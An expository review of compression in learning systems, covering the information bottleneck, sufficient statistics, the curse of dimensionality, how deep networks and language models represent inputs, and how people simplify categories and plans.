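A summary can sometimes be much shorter than the input without losing anything relevant. Suppose a statistician flips a coin 100 times to find out whether it is biased. The order of the results does not matter, so the number of heads is as useful as the full record. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. It is minimal if it can be calculated from every other sufficient statistic, so that nothing more can be discarded without loss. For a fair coin, the full record takes 100 bits. The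 number of heads has only 101 possible values, so it fits in seven bits. Because counts near 50 are the most common, a good code can reduce this to about 4.4 bits on average.

In the notation of the bottleneck, a sufficient summary has I(T; Y) = I(X; Y), the most that any summary of X can have. A minimal sufficient summary does this with the smallest possible I(T; X). The bottleneck's solution approaches a minimal sufficient summary as β becomes very large, when no reduction in I(T; X) justifies losing relevant information.

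Exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for special distributions. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) and the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) both give this as the motive for the bottleneck. If each detail of the input slightly shifts the prediction about Y, an exact summary has to keep nearly every detail. The bottleneck lets a system give up some relevant information for a much shorter summary.

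### Reconstructing, predicting and acting

An animal has nobody to choose Y for it. Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby (2018), in *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation*, proposed a general answer. Shannon had deliberately left the meaning of messages out of his theory, but some bits are clearly worth more to an organism than others. They argued that the only bits that can contribute to its fitness are bits about the future. Some time always passes between sensing and acting, so information helps only if it bears on how the world will be when the action takes effect. But the organism can build its summary only from what it has already sensed. The best summary is therefore the one that maximizes

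I(T; future) − λ I(T; past),

which is the information bottleneck with the future as Y, and with λ as the price of memory.

This objective allows a lot of compression. A record that covers twice as much time needs about twice as many bits, but the information it gives about the future grows more slowly than its length. Bialek and colleagues worked out the case of a fluctuating signal under random noise. Their result implies that if a greenhouse's temperature drifts and its thermometer is noisy, the entire history of readings can be reduced to one number, an average that gives the most weight to recent readings. The noisier the thermometer, the further back the average should reach. The same average is the best estimate of the present temperature.

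What a summary needs to keep depends heavily on whether it is meant to reconstruct the input, to predict, or to choose actions. Suppose each of the forager's 20 cues is as likely to be present as absent. Ten flicker at random from one moment to the next, like glints of light on leaves. The other ten persist, and they include the three that matter.

| Purpose of the summary | What it has to keep | Bits |
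|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the present input | All 20 cues | 20 |
| Predict the next input | The ten persistent cues | 10 |
| Predict present and future rewards | The three cues that matter | 3 |
| Pick the best action | The action itself | At most 2 |

A summary that keeps only predictive information discards the flicker, which is useless to a forager that needs a moment to act. But it keeps seven cues that are predictable and have no bearing on food, so predictive information is at best a stand-in for what an animal needs. Bialek and colleagues recognized this gap. They conjectured, but did not claim to show, that under reasonable conditions an organism that gets the most fitness for its resources also gets the most predictive information for its memory. The two-bit summary takes the least memory, but it is too little for a forager that is still learning.

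Efficiency and prediction can favour keeping opposite parts of the input. In what neuroscientists call predictive coding, a nerve cell saves energy by signalling only the part of its input that could not be predicted from its neighbours, whereas a predictive summary keeps the predictable part. Gershman Lab describes a tension between the two, but adds that a predictive code still has to store its predictions somewhere, such as in the connections between cells, and that whatever reads the signal needs them too.

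### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

Engineers face the same choice when they build world models. A world model is information inside an agent that could be used to predict how its actions will affect its environment. A robot's camera supplies millions of pixel values, and a model that predicts each of them uses capacity on details such as the texture of the carpet. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes systems that instead encode what the agent has seen into a summary z and learn to predict the next summary from the current one and the action taken.

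The main designs differ in how they train the encoder. PlaNet and Dreamer train it partly to reconstruct the image. The JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) family instead trains the system to predict the summary of what comes next. A third approach trains the summary to predict rewards or values. Theorists call a model value-equivalent if it gives the same values as the real environment for the policies of interest. Such a model can be wrong about everything else, including what the robot will see.

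When a system is trained to predict its own summaries, its encoder can make them perfectly predictable by giving every input the same summary, but the result is useless. Zhu describes how LeWorldModel, a recent system in the JEPA family, avoids this collapse. Its training pushes the summaries towards a distribution with equal spread in every direction, which identical summaries cannot have. With this addition, the encoder and the predictor train stably together. Even without a complete collapse, an encoder may keep whatever is easy to predict and drop something that planning requires.

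Freed and colleagues' VIBES did about as well on robotic manipulation as a larger system that reconstructs images, which is evidence that summaries can replace pixels. Zhu calls a summary control-sufficient if an agent that relies on it can do as well as one that has the full history. A summary can be used to predict the next summary accurately without meeting this demanding standard.

### A thousandfold saving on images

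Dubois, Bloem-Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, asked how many bits an image needs if only software will ever use it. They did not assume that anyone knows the future tasks in advance. Instead they considered every task whose answer stays the same under certain changes to the input, such as a small rotation or a change of brightness. Let M(X) be a label that is the same for two inputs if and only if such changes turn one into the other. The lowest rate that serves all these tasks is then

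H[M(X)] − δ,

where δ is the loss of predictive accuracy, in bits, that the user will accept on any of them. In the coin example M is the number of heads, because reordering the flips makes no difference. The formula also has a simple price: each bit of predictive loss the user accepts saves exactly one bit of storage.

To test the idea on photographs, they used CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images with their captions. They reasoned that CLIP would keep roughly what a detailed caption contains. They left CLIP unchanged, trained a small compressor on its output, and used the result on eight sets of images that the compressor had never seen. The table shows four of these sets, with accuracy given as the percentage of images that a simple classifier labels correctly.

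| Images | Bits per image as JPEG | Bits per image after compression | Accuracy from CLIP's full output | Accuracy after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday photographs) | 1,490,000 | 1,350 | 76.5 | 76.3 |
| Cars | 192,000 | 1,470 | 80.8 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR10 (very small pictures) | 10,500 | 1,410 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| PCam (tissue slides) | 96,000 | 1,490 | 84.5 | 80.9 |

On ImageNet, the method used 1,104 times fewer bits than JPEG. A strong conventional classifier using the original images scored 76.1 per cent, slightly less than the compressed version. CLIP accounts for about a hundredfold reduction and the added compressor for another elevenfold. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because JPEG is designed to keep pictures looking right to people. The bit count also excludes the encoder, which was trained on 400 million examples. The loss of 3.6 points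 on tissue slides suggests that a caption would not always mention what matters in a medical image.

### When the goal changes

ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so identifying an image's category takes at most ten bits. The compressed image takes 1,350 bits, and the extra bits make it useful for recognizing cars, pets and food as well. Dubois and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits to measure how many extra bits this generality requires. They trained three compressors that all preserved the identity of the digit but ignored progressively more of everything else. These used 185.3, 79.0 and 5.7 bits per image, compared with a theoretical minimum of 3.3 bits for the digit alone.

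The short summary is no use for a task outside its range. Suppose the statistician has kept only the number of heads, 50 out of 100, and a colleague then asks whether somebody invented the results. People who make up coin flips tend to switch between heads and tails too often, so the colleague wants to know the number of switches. With 50 heads, there could have been anywhere from one switch to 99. Further processing can't help, because nothing calculated from a summary contains more information about the flips than the summary does. Keeping both counts would have taken nearly nine bits instead of 4.4. Keeping enough information to answer any question about the flips would take the full 100.

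Dubois and colleagues acknowledge the same danger in their own system. Software that has only the caption-like summary of an image may be unable to tell which pixels belong to which object. They suggest keeping one original and compressing the duplicates, an approach that would work better for an archive than for an animal.

A forager that might later need water, shelter, or a different fruit has to keep some cues that it does not need now. Each extra cue adds only one bit to the summary but doubles the number of states in the table. At the pace assumed earlier, the forager can learn about the three cues that matter today in under six hours, but it needs about two weeks if it keeps five more.

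## How do deep networks cope with high-dimensional input, and do they compress it?

The forager learns quickly only because its summary drops most of its cues. Deep neural networks learn from far more variables, usually without anyone removing any first. A standard network for recognizing photographs takes in 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each) and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors.

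A deep network could cope with high-dimensional input because the function it has to learn is simpler than the number of inputs suggests. It could also compress the input from layer to layer. Mathematicians have worked out much of the theory of simple functions. Whether networks compress their input is an empirical question, and researchers have disagreed about it for nearly a decade.

### The price of assuming only smoothness

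Suppose a learner has to estimate a function from noisy examples and knows only that the function is smooth, meaning here that a small change in the input never produces a large change in the output. All values lie between 0 and 1, and an error of e is acceptable. The learner can divide the range of each of the d variables into intervals of width e, which cuts the space into (1/e)^d boxes. The function is nearly constant within a box, so averaging the examples there gives a good estimate. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so each box needs about (1/e)^2 of them. The total is

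(1/e)^d × (1/e)^2 = (1/e)^(2+d).

At e = 0.1, a function of two variables needs about 10^4 examples, a function of ten needs 10^12, and a function of 100 needs 10^102. Statisticians have proved that no method does much better on the hardest functions of this kind. If the function has s bounded derivatives, meaning that its slope also changes gradually, as does the slope of its slope, and so on, the exponent falls to 2 + d/s. A function of 100 variables would need 50 bounded derivatives to be as easy to learn as a function of two variables with one.

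### Functions with small parts

Learning becomes far cheaper if the function consists of parts that each take only a few inputs. Suppose the greenhouse has eight instruments. The controller combines their readings in pairs to get four intermediate values, combines those in pairs to get two, and combines the two to get the right amount of heating:

f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

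The function has eight inputs, but none of its seven parts takes more than two.

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, worked out how many units a network needs to approximate a function like this. A shallow network has one layer of units between input and output, and a deep network has several. With n inputs, a shallow network needs about (1/e)^(n/s) units, and a deep network whose wiring matches the function needs about (n − 1) × (1/e)^(2/s). The table gives both counts for s = 1 and e = 0.1, leaving out constant factors.

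| Inputs | Units in a shallow network | Units in a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 8 | 100 million | 700 |
| 16 | 10^16 | 1,500 |

The deep network needs so few units because it approximates each part separately. Each of the seven parts is a function of two variables and takes 100 units, for a total of 700. Errors in the early parts feed into the later ones, but small errors stay small because the later parts are smooth. The network can have extra connections, as long as it includes the ones the function uses.

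A shallow network needs 100 million units for the hardest smooth function of eight variables, but some functions built from small parts are easy for it. For example, a single unit can compute the sum of eight readings. Poggio and colleagues therefore also collected cases in which shallow networks provably need exponentially more units. All these results are about whether suitable weights exist, and training might still fail to find them.

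The amount of data needed follows a similar pattern. According to *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the rate at which a deep network's error falls with more examples depends on the largest number of inputs to any one part, not on the total number of inputs. In the greenhouse, the largest number of inputs to any one part is two.

Recognizing photographs may be a task of this kind. Whether a pixel lies on an edge depends on its neighbours, whether the edge belongs to an eye depends on other edges nearby, and so on. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, build in this locality by giving each unit input from only a small patch of the previous layer. Units at different positions usually share the same weights, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one place can detect it anywhere in the picture. Poggio and colleagues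 attribute the exponential saving to the small patches, not the shared weights. When they trained networks on small photographs, locally connected networks, even those without shared weights, did much better than networks in which every unit received input from the whole previous layer.

Shared weights exploit a symmetry, since a cat is still a cat if it moves to the left. Some symmetries alone greatly reduce the number of cases to distinguish. If the forager's best action depended only on how many of its 20 cues were present, not on which ones, its 1,048,576 possible inputs would reduce to 21 cases.

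### Why useful functions might have small parts

These theorems don't guarantee that recognizing a cat is a function with small parts. In a 2017 paper, Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick looked to physics for a reason why it might be. The formulas physicists use for a system's energy mostly multiply together only two, three or four variables at a time. Objects interact mainly with their neighbours, and the same laws hold everywhere.

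Locality and symmetry greatly reduce the number of parameters a model needs. A picture of a million pixels has about 500 billion pairs of pixels, and a model of how every pair interacts needs a parameter for each. If only adjacent pixels interact, it needs about 2 million. If they also interact the same way everywhere in the picture, it needs two, one for horizontal neighbours and one for vertical. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick added that much of the data people care about comes from a sequence of simple steps. For example, a few physical quantities produce a pattern of light, and a camera turns the light into pixels. A deep network can undo such steps one layer at a time. The three also calculated that a network with a single hidden layer needs 2^n units to multiply n numbers. A deep network can multiply them in pairs, using four units per multiplication, so 20 numbers take 76 units instead of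 about a million.

Physical laws do not settle how people sort pictures into cats and dogs, however, and Poggio and colleagues thought that explanations of this kind were not yet rigorous. *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) gives a different reason, from the theory of computation. A computer program that runs in a reasonable time is a long sequence of elementary operations, each of which takes only a few inputs. Every function that a computer can calculate efficiently is therefore built from parts that each take only a few inputs, a property Poggio calls sparse compositionality. A general smooth function of 1,000 variables would take about 10^1000 parameters to approximate to within 0.1, but a function that a computer can calculate efficiently never needs that many.

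The argument shows that a suitable network of moderate size exists for any such function, but not that the function can be learned from examples. A computer can encrypt a message quickly, in steps that each take a few inputs, but cryptographers design ciphers so that no practical number of examples reveals the key. Poggio argues that the parts of a function can be learned one at a time if the data expose them separately. A cipher's outputs do not, and whether ordinary experience does is an empirical question. Poggio also leaves open whether everything a brain does is efficiently computable. He expects language and reasoning to be, but thinks that emotions, drives and the regulation of the body might not be.

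### Data that fill little of the space

A learner can also escape the curse if the data occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Suppose a fixed camera photographs a cup on a turntable. Each photograph has a million pixels, but only the angle of the table varies, so the photographs lie along a closed curve. The intrinsic dimension of data is the number of variables needed to describe where they lie, which here is one. Setting d = 1 in the formula for smooth functions gives an estimate of about 1,000 examples for an error of 0.1.

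Natural photographs vary in many more ways than that, but Pope and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet is several orders of magnitude lower than the number of values in each picture. They also found that image collections with higher intrinsic dimension tend to be harder to learn. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) recount both findings in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. Researchers still debate how well smooth, low-dimensional surfaces describe real data. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, cite evidence that different classes of image lie on separate surfaces, each with its own dimension.

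### Escaping the curse without a shorter state

Small parts, symmetry and low intrinsic dimension all limit what a learner has to find out, but they do not by themselves require it to form a compressed summary. Low intrinsic dimension also helps a program that stores the cup photographs whole and answers a question about a new one by finding the most similar stored photograph. Sharpening a photograph is a function with small parts, because each new pixel depends on a few old ones, but its output is as large as its input.

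The greenhouse function narrows from eight values to four, then two, then one, because it has a single output and uses each reading once. Poggio's general definition allows every layer to change a few values and pass on the rest unchanged, so the state need never shrink. Deep networks achieve the learning rate in *New Approximation Results* without first selecting variables or reducing the dimension of the input, which the paper counts as an advantage because such steps can introduce bias. Bellman and Dreyfus's polynomials similarly saved memory by using a short rule while keeping the full input.

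Many working networks do not reduce their input to fewer numbers. Pereg (2026), in *Information Theoretic Perspective on Representation Learning*, blames loose use of terms from information theory for the belief that a learned representation is always a compressed version of the input. The standard image classification network does reduce its 150,528 input numbers to 2,048 before it classifies the object. Classification makes compression easy because any two pictures of the same kind of object can share an internal state. A network that cleans up or translates a signal needs a different output for each input, so its states must differ too. Pereg describes one such network that turns 30 input numbers into 1,000, which need not lose any of the information in the original 30.

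### The dispute over compression in training

The claim that networks compress as they learn became famous with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They followed each layer during training and estimated two quantities from the information bottleneck, the number of bits the layer carries about the input and the number it carries about the correct answer. Training seemed to have a short fitting phase, in which both numbers rose, and a much longer compression phase, in which the layers slowly lost information about the input while still gaining information about the answer. By the compression phase, the corrections to the weights had become mostly random, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought this random drift removed irrelevant detail. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they also held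 that the compression phase enables a network to do well on new examples.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2018. The original networks used units whose output levels off at −1 and 1. As training increases the weights, more outputs end up near those limits. The original researchers estimated information by sorting outputs into bins, and outputs near the same limit fall into the same bin, so the estimate drops. Saxe and colleagues did not find the same pattern with rectified linear units, a more common type whose output has no upper limit.

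One difficulty is that the amount of information a layer keeps about its input is hard to define. If a layer's outputs are exact real numbers, two different inputs almost always produce different outputs, so the layer loses no information. To get a figure that changes during training, researchers have to round the outputs or add noise, and the result depends on how they do it. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the apparent loss of information came from clustering, in which the outputs for similar inputs move closer together.

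Later experiments did not settle the dispute. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both a fitting and a compression phase in a network of rectified linear units trained on handwritten digits, although Saxe and colleagues had denied that pattern for this type of unit. *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy* (2019) found compression mainly on the training data. Engineers often stop training once performance on separate test data no longer improves, and in these experiments that point usually came before compression began. Compression may therefore be a sign of overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its training examples, and that would be nearly the opposite of the 2017 claim. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale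 compression phase, and the number of fitting and compression phases seemed to vary from layer to layer. Some networks compress by some measures, but the evidence does not support a general law that training compresses or that compression explains success.

### Dimension across the layers

Other researchers have estimated the intrinsic dimension of a network's states at each layer from the distances between neighbouring states. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows as r^d, so doubling the number of neighbours requires a radius about 2^(1/d) times as large. That factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and only 1.035 in 20 dimensions. The researchers measure the distances from each state to a nearer and a farther neighbour and estimate d from the ratio.

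Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that the estimated dimension in image networks rises over the early layers and then falls towards the output. Networks that ended with a lower dimension tended to do better on new images. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) looked for the same rise and fall in five language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They fed the models thousands of 20-token passages and recorded the state at the last token in every layer. In a transformer, this state draws on those at earlier tokens. Each state had 4,096 numbers, but the estimated dimension was in the tens.

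In four of the five models, the dimension rose from about the sixth or seventh layer and had mostly fallen again by the twentieth. The peak was absent in untrained models and grew during training, and the dimension was much lower for passages with shuffled words. The layers at the peak were also the first from which a simple program could reliably identify grammatical and semantic properties of the text. By this measure, the dimension rises during language processing and falls afterwards.

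Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, found the peak in six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They then compared pairs of sentences that differ in grammatical complexity, and found a higher dimension when clauses were nested inside one another with "that" than when the same clauses were joined with "and". *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives peak values of about 19 to 22 for six smaller models, which is 1 to 3 per cent of the number of values in each state. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a range of 5 to 38. It also reports that the better-performing Llama models had a lower dimension in the last layer, but describes this as only a weak guide to performance.

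These figures may not show the heavy compression they suggest, because Schulte and Rügamer proved that the rise cannot be a rise in true intrinsic dimension. Each layer of a typical network stretches distances by at most some fixed factor. It can bend, fold or flatten a sheet but cannot turn it into a solid block, so the true dimension never increases from one layer to the next. For a language model the true dimension is zero, because its inputs are finite strings from a finite vocabulary and produce a set of separate points.

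Schulte and Rügamer found that in the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio towards one and the estimate up. The estimates also closely match a measure of how evenly the states vary in different directions. The rise and fall is therefore a real and repeatable feature of trained networks, but it describes how widely a layer spreads its states out. The absolute values are also doubtful because the estimators fall further below the true dimension as it increases, so an estimate of 20 is better taken as a minimum.

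Osman and colleagues also found that comparisons of dimension can mislead when words repeat at different rates. They compared 10,000 passages ending in nouns with 10,000 ending in prepositions, estimating dimension from each state's 128 nearest neighbours, and the nouns appeared to have the higher dimension. The sample contained over 2,600 different nouns, with fewer than four passages each on average, so the neighbours of any noun had to include other nouns. It contained only about 43 prepositions, with some 230 passages each, so the neighbours of "under" were mostly other uses of "under". The noun estimate therefore reflected the variety of the vocabulary, while the preposition estimate reflected the variety of contexts for a single word. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each class and 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

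Even an accurate low estimate of intrinsic dimension would not prove that the network had discarded anything. The photographs of the cup have an intrinsic dimension of one before any network processes them, and so does a perfect copy of them. Changes in dimension during training are more informative, but they go in both directions. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the dimension rose as a model learned language from scratch. *Less is More* (2025) found that further training on a particular set of texts lowered it in every layer. The same paper examined networks that memorize their training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. In those networks, the dimension dropped at the same time as the answers improved.

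### Language models and human categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, asked whether language models and people balance brevity and detail in the same way. They took human judgements from three classic 1970s psychology experiments, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. Participants had also rated how typical each item is of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues then took the numerical states, or embeddings, that more than 40 models produce for the same words. They used k-means, a standard method that groups nearby points, to sort these into as many clusters as there were human categories.

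The clusters matched the human categories well above chance, with an average score of about 0.55 at the best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Model size mattered little. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger. The models matched human judgments less well within categories. If they organized birds as people do, the state for "robin" would be closer to the state for "bird" than the state for "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

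Shani and colleagues then scored each grouping for efficiency by adding two costs:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group).

I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. With 552 items in ten equal groups, it is about 3.3 of the 9.1 bits needed to identify an item. The other term is high when a group contains items that lie far apart. A lower total is better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of groups tested. The paper concludes that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because they are useful for flexible reasoning.

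The comparison favours the models. Its distance term needs coordinates for every item, and those come from embeddings, not from anything measured in people. K-means is designed to make that term small, whereas the people who sorted furniture from birds in the 1970s were not trying to minimize distances in a language model. The clusters would therefore be expected to score lower even if models and people compressed to the same extent. The weak match with typicality does not have this problem, so it is better evidence of a difference. The paper also found that the models' efficiency scores did not correlate with their results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which counts against treating compression as a route to ability. Shani and colleagues could include only models whose internal states are open to inspection, which left out the leading commercial ones.

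### Tracking hidden causes

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a theory of what a network's states should be, whereas studies of dimension and clustering count or group the states without one. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are artificial processes that move among hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An ideal observer who knows the process but sees only the symbols can keep a running probability for each hidden state. This set of probabilities, called a belief state, contains all the information the past symbols give about future ones.

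One of their examples repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. Suppose an observer who doesn't know the position in the cycle sees 0 followed by 1. The next digit must be the random one, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the observer instead sees 1 followed by 0, the next digit could be either of the two fixed ones, and 0 and 1 are again equally likely. An observer predicting only the next digit could treat these two histories as the same. But the digit after next is certain to be 0 in the first history and has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second, so an observer who merged them would predict that digit worse.

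For one process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to look for this pattern in the 64 numbers of the network's final state, and found a close match in a two-dimensional slice. The pattern collapsed when they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence. In another process, many belief states share the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's states closely fitted distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly fitted distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The networks had kept distinctions that they needed only to predict later symbols.

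This is good evidence that the networks hold the right summary, but weaker evidence that they hold only the summary, because a regression that finds the belief state in two dimensions doesn't show what the other 62 contain. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, counted all the dimensions in use. They ran five hidden processes at once and combined the five outputs into a single symbol, so nothing in the data marked the separate parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the five processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's states fell from about 100 before training to 11 after. A larger network with 480 numbers per state, which had room for all 242 dimensions, showed the same strong preference for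 few dimensions.

When the processes are independent, tracking them separately loses nothing. Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the symbols with random ones, which made separate tracking less accurate. The networks' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions early in training. Where the noise was heavy, they later expanded and recovered some of the lost accuracy. The networks were large enough to avoid this early compression, so it seems to come from an inductive bias, an assumption built into the way they learn. This is the clearest case in this literature of networks compressing more than their size required, although the networks had only four layers and the data were artificial.

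In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) ran the test on text closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea nudged its internal state in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. About every 20 tokens, the direction changed to one of its two neighbours. A new network trained only on this text learned to track the hidden direction. A regression on its best layer recovered the ideal observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49 and identified the right direction 58 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for the ideal observer. But a control network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random among the eight reached an R² of 0.41 on the ring-ordered text. Most of the success therefore came from recognizing the directions, and only a small part from knowing how they follow one another. Still, of the 2,520 possible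 ways to arrange eight states in a ring, the true one fitted the trained network's activity best, and it did not stand out in the controls.

### What measures of activity can miss

Most of these methods use the amount of variation in a network's activity as a guide to what matters in it. Experiments in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) undermine this assumption. The researchers trained a small network to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about the same input, one depending on it linearly and the other nonlinearly. The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the answers, the linear question accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation and the nonlinear one for about 5 per cent.

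Counting the dimensions that hold 95 per cent of the variation, which gave 11 in the five-process experiment, could miss a feature of that size. Shai and colleagues also recovered each of the five processes by regression, which showed that their count had missed none of them, but nobody has a list of the features of real language to check against. Comparisons between networks have the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard question looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard one. Much of the bias arises because networks learn easy features first, and it shrank when training began with the hard question.

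Lampinen and colleagues accept that an activity pattern represents something if an observer can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. The belief-state regressions meet the first condition but do not test the second, because they use the network's states without altering them.

Decoding can also fail when the information is present. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The computer's internal states bear no visible relation to the quantities it is adding and multiplying, but anyone with the key can decrypt the result and find the right answer. A researcher without the key who measured the dimension of those states, clustered them or ran regressions on them would find nothing that resembled the calculation.

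## Do people and brains compress what they perceive?

Nobody can count the bits in a person's internal states, but psychologists can test whether adding useless detail to a task slows learning. Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues did this with 886 people recruited online in *Do Additional Features Help or Hurt Category Learning?*. Each participant saw 100 cartoon amoebas, one at a time, and learned by trial and error to call each one a "bivimia" or a "lorifen". The amoebas had 4, 10 or 16 features, each a leg that came in two versions, so an amoeba with 16 features had 65,536 possible forms. In every group of participants, one leg predicted the right name 90 per cent of the time, while the predictive value of the other legs varied between groups.

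| How often each of the other legs predicted the name | Accuracy with 16 legs compared with 4 |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 15 points lower |
| 70% | 11 points lower |
| 90% | No reliable difference |

The curse of dimensionality affects people when they have to find the one feature that matters more than the rest. But people were clearly not using a lookup table, since most groups learned even though 100 trials can cover very few of the 65,536 amoebas.

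The last row is surprising because 16 legs should be better than four if every leg carries independent information. Vong and colleagues suspected that the task had been too easy, so they ran a second experiment with 888 people in which all legs were equally informative but less reliable. When each leg predicted the name 70 per cent of the time, someone who knew this and combined all the legs would be right about 78 per cent of the time with four legs and 95 per cent with 16. Participants were right about 63 per cent of the time in the final block of trials, however many legs there were, which is less than the 70 per cent they would have averaged by always relying on the same leg.

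Vong and colleagues compared these results with computer models of learning. An ideal learner that used every leg did far better than people. The model that best matched most individuals learned about one leg on each trial, based its decision on that leg alone, and tended to return to legs that had predicted well before. Extra legs make such a learner less accurate whenever they are less reliable than the best leg, because it uses the less reliable legs on more trials. If all the legs are equally reliable, it doesn't matter which one the learner uses. The cause of the limit is unclear. It may be memory, or people may have a reasonable inductive bias, because the features of real animals and objects are correlated and a few of them often give as much information as many.

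### Learning what to attend to

In *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms*, Niv, Daniel and colleagues (2015) proposed that the brain reduces a problem to the dimensions that predict reward. Their participants chose among pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture, with three options for each. Only one dimension mattered at a time, and one option within it, such as red, made a reward more likely. A learner that valued every picture separately would have 27 values to learn, while one that knew colour was relevant would have three. Brain imaging linked the choice of dimension to areas of the parietal and prefrontal cortex that control attention. Niv and colleagues concluded that these areas work with reward learning in the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, to solve the curse of dimensionality.

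*Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments* (2017) used eye tracking and brain imaging to follow people's attention during a similar task. Attention affected both how people valued the options and how much they learned from the result, and what they learned changed what they attended to next. Like the forager, a person needs an encoder to learn quickly but has to learn to get one. People seem to use more than one method for this. In *Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically*, participants built their own pictures from the same kinds of features, and combined gradual learning of values with explicit guesses about the rule.

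In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and Cohen offer a reason why people can handle so few things at once. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions, a system with a separate code for every combination would need 1,000 codes. A system that codes colour, shape and position separately needs only 30, and can describe a purple star in the top corner even if it has never seen one. But it must quickly link the right colour to the right shape in each scene, and Frankland and colleagues argue that this temporary linking leaves very little capacity. Their model reproduces people's limits in short-term memory and in counting at a glance. On this account, narrow capacity results from using a code that avoids the curse of dimensionality, whereas the usual account treats narrow capacity as the reason for compressing.

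### Planning with part of the problem

A person can see a whole scene and still plan with only part of it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked 161 people to move a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. Ho and colleagues compared the ratings with the simplification that an ideal planner would choose. They gave each possible set of obstacles, c, the value

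VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan for a maze that contains only those obstacles, U is how well that plan works in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the set. Each move costs one point and so does each obstacle, so an obstacle is worth including only if ignoring it would cost more than one extra move.

The ideal simplification predicted which obstacles people noticed. It also predicted what they remembered in a further experiment, where some obstacles were far from the best route but strongly affected which route was best. To check that people had not just remembered whatever caught the eye, Ho and colleagues showed the same patterns to a group with no route to plan. Another group followed a trail of crumbs along somebody else's route. The ideal simplification still explained part of the planners' memory after accounting for the results from both groups.

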